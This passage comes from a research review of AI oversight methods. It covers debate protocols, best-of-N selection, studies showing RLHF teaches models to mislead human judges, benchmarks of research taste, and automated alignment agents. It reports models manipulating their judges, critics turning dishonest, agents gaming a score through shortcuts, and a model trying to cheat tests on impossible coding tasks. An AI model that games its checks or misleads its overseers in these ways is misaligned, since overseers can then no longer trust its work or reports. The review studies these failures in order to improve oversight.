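The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed stable for much longer under debate than in the single-player version, where it fell steadily. In that version, the model had learned to add text aimed at influencing the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its outputs by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

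Two simpler remedies did worse than the single-player baseline. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, possibly because the format interfered with the model's reasoning. This matters for process feedback because a format that is easier to check can make the work worse.

#### The word limit

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented the collapse. But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in so few words.

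The default prompt told the critic to confirm right solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was right, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic because they would keep only the model's first answer after training. This is reasonable as long as the critiques improve that answer, but such a critic would be a poor adviser to users.

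Training the critic to be both honest and persuasive was difficult. A critic learned to classify solutions correctly fairly well when the researchers used the answer key to reward it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed too rarely in response to the critic.

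#### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest in the single-player version, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the model could also reply to the critic. With the reply, the model trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critic but no reply. Early experiments with the standard judge found no benefit from the reply.

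This result suggests that extra rounds can partly compensate for a weak judge. The extra round improved the verdicts, but not always because the debaters argued better. In the transcripts, critics often bluffed and the model's replies became more aggressive.

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang tested whether the size of this gap matters more than the judge's skill. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less deeply by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). The capability gap was more weakly correlated with how deeply judges were fooled (−0.30), and that correlation was not significant. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it trained. Until there is better evidence, designers should report both the gap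 and the judge's initial skill.

#### Prompting the model to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. The judge's verdicts again held up better under debate. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier for training to override than a learned tendency to deceive.

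### Separating oversight from capability

This design controls for capability better than most. All three versions start with the same model and use the same problems, so a stronger starting model can't explain debate's advantage. The first two also share the same judge. The verified-reward version shows that the model had room to improve, and measuring the judge's verdicts separately shows whether supervision got worse.

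The two versions also differed in how strongly they trained the model to write solutions. The learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the model, was set to a quarter of the single-player rate under debate to keep the two-player training stable. Debate also used only about half of each batch to train the model to write solutions, and the other half to train it to criticise them. After the same number of steps, the single-player model had therefore been trained more strongly to win the judge's approval. Slower training could explain some of debate's apparent resistance to reward hacking.

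Slower training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because debate also reached a higher peak. But a lower learning rate might raise the peak too, and Kenton and colleagues report no single-player run with the lower rate. Learning to criticise solutions might also teach the shared model some mathematics, which would be a gain in capability rather than oversight.

Two further runs would help separate these explanations. One would train the single-player version with the lower learning rate and half as many solutions per batch. The other would train the critic as usual but hide its critiques from the judge when the judge scores solutions. If debate still did better than both, it would most likely be because the critiques improved the judge's verdicts.

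### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one by another team. In that experiment, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of that experiment's easier problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

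A model can improve even when its judge performs badly. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but they still receive twice the average reward of wrong ones, so training favours right solutions. However, this difference may disappear or reverse as the critic improves.

Whether such a run counts as a success depends on what the protocol is for. If developers keep only the model's first answer, its accuracy matters most, and the bad verdicts are mainly a warning about what further training might do. If someone will rely on the verdicts when the model is in use, the protocol has failed, and reporting only the model's accuracy would hide that.

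A reward scheme based on sound theory doesn't guarantee good results either. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) carefully matched the rewards in a debate game to the assumptions of the theory behind it, then trained models to play. They still present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

In an earlier experiment, Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants produced no such gain. But the debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model choose better answers.

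### Best-of-N selection as a cheaper test

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether best-of-*N* selection could predict the effects of training. In this method, the judge picks the best of *N* solutions from a model that doesn't change. Increasing *N* selects more strongly for solutions the judge rates highly.

The group generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and, for some comparisons, 20 replies to each critique. From such a pool, the effect of any amount of selection follows directly. If solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 50 (highest) by the judge's score, and we draw *n* of them with replacement and keep the best, then

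chance of keeping the solution with rank *k* = (*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The solution the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of appearing in one draw and an 18% chance of appearing in ten. The same method selects the critiques that most lower the judge's score. The experimenter can then vary the selection pressure on solutions and critiques separately and check whether the selected solutions are correct.

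Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and arguments, and a smaller Qwen model judged them in the main experiment. When the researchers selected solutions by the judge's approval, without a critic, approval rose but accuracy fell on programming problems. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, an earlier and easier set than ARC-AGI-2, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced overfitting to the judge on programming problems and formal proofs. Allowing replies to the critic helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where letting the model think longer worked better than debate.

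Selecting stronger critiques added no clear benefit beyond having a critic at all. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, whose early runs with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline, and who conclude that the critic has to train alongside the model. But best-of-*N* selection can choose only from outputs the model already produces, while a long training run may teach the model ways to get past a frozen critic that would almost never appear among 50 samples.

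The results are also imprecise, because the main experiment covered only 28 questions. Selection treats every question separately, so it can't show a model learning one way to influence the judge and using it everywhere. Kenton and colleagues think much reward hacking spreads this way. The method is still useful for rejecting bad protocols, because there is little reason to pay for a full training run if mild selection already lowers accuracy. Generating the full set of outputs still cost about $500 per question, though.

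### Human judges after feedback training

Training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to notice, even if nobody intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged the same model before and after fairly ordinary feedback training. On QuALITY, 35 people had three minutes to check the model's answer and argument against the story. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell participants which version of the model they were judging.

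For QuALITY, the researchers trained the model with two rewards, one that predicted people's judgments of similar arguments and one that predicted general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
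|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. With the first reward, people caught 35% of the wrong answers on QuALITY, down from 59%. The researchers calculated both rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the drop can't be due to the model failing different questions. The wrong answers had become more convincing. Arguments were more consistent and better supported by selected or invented evidence, and programs were harder to read.

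Participants made a similar effort with both versions. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY each time, and on programming they spent slightly longer with the trained version (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the training, so a few careless people did not cause the result. As a further control, other models were trained on true correctness. They became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward is a better explanation than reinforcement learning in general.

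The models had about seven billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. People with more time or expertise might also have caught more errors. But the experiment shows that a catch rate measured before training can be very different from the rate afterwards.

It also shows why deliberately planted errors are an imperfect substitute for errors that arise in training. A detector that reads a model's internal activity identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

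Participants worked without a critic or any other protocol. To test whether a critic would help, an experimenter could give half the participants critiques of both versions' answers and compare how far the catch rate falls in each group. If the critic helped equally with both versions, it would raise the catch rate, but training would still lower that rate by as much.

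## Testing where there is no answer key

Researchers had to know which answers were wrong to show that feedback training made a model's mistakes more convincing. Almost every oversight experiment depends on an answer key like this. But oversight matters most where nobody has one, such as when deciding whether a research plan is worth pursuing or whether a new model is safe to release. To test oversight on these questions, experimenters need a substitute for the key, such as planted faults, outcomes that become known later, agreement between independent judges, or expert labels. An error in the substitute can be mistaken for an error by the judge.

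### Planted faults

An experimenter who hides errors in a piece of work knows where they are, even if nobody can say whether the rest is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with AI safety research. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with help from other agents.

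Planted faults can also help to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults and 8 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found 80% of them and two remain. If they catch 20% of real faults, 32 remain. Reviewers can't tell from this experiment which is true, but real faults may be harder to find. The detector described earlier identified deliberately trained flaws almost perfectly but did little better than chance on flaws that arose in ordinary feedback training.

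False alarms are also hard to count. A reviewer who objects to a passage with no planted fault may have found a fault that was already there, so somebody has to check each objection.

### Outcomes known only later

For some questions, an answer key becomes available later. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals based on literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, a model with a better idea than anyone published would also score badly, because the test scores proposals on their similarity to published research.

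*TastyBench* (2025) instead tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Its creators suspected that this was a flawed proxy, and a paper can gather citations because its topic is fashionable.

These tests also become unreliable once a model has trained on the later publications, because it may remember the outcome instead of predicting it. For safety decisions, waiting for the outcome may not be an option, since the outcome may be harm caused by a model that developers have already released.

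### Agreement between judges

If several judges independently reach the same verdict, their agreement is evidence for it. But judges often make the same mistakes. In one panel, nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes, and the researchers needed reference answers to discover this. Adding human reviewers helps only partly, because people from the same field may also share assumptions.

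### Expert labels

Sandwiching experiments rely on experts to say which answers are right, which works well if the experts agree. Experts often disagree about which of two AI safety research proposals is better, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected expert labels for this question. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

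Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise this figure. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, members of the other pair agreed with that researcher's preference 68% of the time.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten comparisons. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with those labels 77% of the time. The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the close calls that a research manager might most want help with.

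Recordings of the discussions suggest why researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both found the text confusing. In another 44%, they had different expectations, such as about how well a technique would generalise, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Researchers who value novelty differently may never agree, even if more careful reading can fix their misunderstandings.

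#### The noise ceiling

Errors in the labels limit the score that even a perfect judge could achieve. This limit is the *noise ceiling*. To estimate it, suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two experts are each right with probability *e*, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *e*² + (1 − *e*)², and therefore *e* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

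A perfect judge matches the label whenever the label is right, so *e* is also the ceiling.

| Labels | Agreement between researchers | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The 92 pairs in the benchmark | 77% | 87% |

With the unfiltered labels, a perfect judge would score only about 62%. The estimate for the final benchmark is too low if the confident researchers who supplied the labels were more accurate than the others. Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because they raise agreement without making the labels any better. If most researchers overrate a fashionable method, a judge who recognises its weakness will lose points.

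#### What the models' scores show

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 independent pairs, the standard error of a guessing model's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests, and Fable 5's score is at the top of that range. It was also the highest score among the 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be about 40%.

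The pairs are not independent either, because they come from only 50 proposals. If they contained as much information as 46 independent pairs, the standard error would rise to 7.4 points.

Some details suggest that Fable 5 was not simply guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which means it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

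The lowest score among the 19 models was about 41%, which guessing could also produce. Only a score below about 40% would be clearly worse than guessing. Even a score that low might reflect a consistent preference that the researchers don't share, such as favoring proposals that answer the prompt.

#### Two explanations

One explanation for these results is that research judgement doesn't improve with general capability. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the benchmark, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. If this explanation is right, developers can't expect the next model to be a better judge of research just because it is better at mathematics or programming.

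The other explanation is that the labels are too noisy and too few to show an improvement. If 87% of the labels are right, a true gain of ten points appears as about seven. That is roughly the standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 92 pairs. Using the same pairs for both models reduces the error somewhat, but the benchmark could still easily miss such a gain. Even to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a score of 60% from guessing, a test would need about 195 independent pairs.

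Noise in the labels can't easily explain why the models did worse than the researchers, because the researchers' estimated 77% is measured against the same labels. But the comparison slightly favours the researchers, because they had discussed each proposal with a colleague, while each model judged alone. The researchers may also share tastes that have little to do with a proposal's quality.

A test that doesn't rely on expert labels produced different results for newer models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. It scored models on how much computing they needed to match the best human expert's result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three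 months since December 2025. At least one part of research judgement has therefore improved quickly.

But Sherburn's models didn't have to choose the problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest ones designed better studies than the published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models may therefore be improving faster at designing experiments than at choosing what to study. Zhong and colleagues' comparison suggests the opposite, since their models did better on broad directions than on concrete approaches, but it measured resemblance rather than quality.

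The results so far are strong evidence against the claim that all research judgement stays flat as models improve. But 92 overlapping pairs are too few to show whether models are getting better at choosing worthwhile safety research.

### When agents can optimise the score

Researchers can work around a missing answer key by choosing a problem that has one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. A server scored each idea they tried by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 1 is perfect.

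Two human researchers had spent seven days adapting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had found their methods on chat data, so Anthropic also tested the best two on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

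Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with a simple way of scoring, so it doesn't prove that the method fails on larger models. But the agents tended to exploit features of the models and data they were given, so the 0.97 result is a poor predictor of results in other settings.

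Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to assess and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The mathematics trick shows that a method can score well without using any supervision, because the performance gap recovered depends only on the strong model's final accuracy. The agents' success shows that they can search very effectively for whatever a measure rewards, but whether this improves oversight depends on how well the measure captures oversight. A flaw in the measure that did little harm when two people tried four methods can matter much more when nine agents try many. Researchers can reduce this risk by reading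 the final methods and testing them on data and models that the agents never received scores for.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, but acknowledges that most alignment problems don't have one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents worked on ten failures, but again only ones that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure. Anthropic suggests that agents may soon produce ideas so easily that checking the results becomes the main bottleneck.

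### Errors that pass human review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could be dangerous even if the agents have no hidden aims. In the plan they criticise, agents do more and more of the research on whether the next model is safe. People and agents then combine the findings to estimate the risk that this model is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing an objective of its own. Some steps require judgments that people get systematically wrong, such as how well the results of an honesty test on a weak model apply to a much stronger one.

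If people train agents on human approval when there is no answer key, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

Scientists have often accepted wrong ideas and corrected them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", an idea that physicists abandoned after experiments and Einstein's theory. Safety researchers may not have that chance, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe could release it before anyone finds the error.

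Even sound studies can mislead when people combine them. Suppose a safe model passes every one of ten tests, while a scheming model passes each test half the time. If we start with a 50% probability of scheming and the tests are independent, ten passes lower that probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass them all. Ten passes then lower the probability of scheming only to about 4.8%, and more tests that share the assumption would hardly lower it further.

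Oversight protocols may not solve this problem. Debate and recursive reward modelling divide a hard question into easier parts, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still need difficult judgments. They also say existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

They explain how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. Much of their evidence from current models concerns errors that people caught, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks. Reviewers also miss mistakes in human safety research, so the argument depends largely on whether agents' mistakes are harder to spot. Experimenters could test this by collecting human and agent studies that later work proved wrong, and comparing how often reviewers who don't know the outcome catch the errors in each group. The comparison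 would still cover only errors that somebody eventually found.
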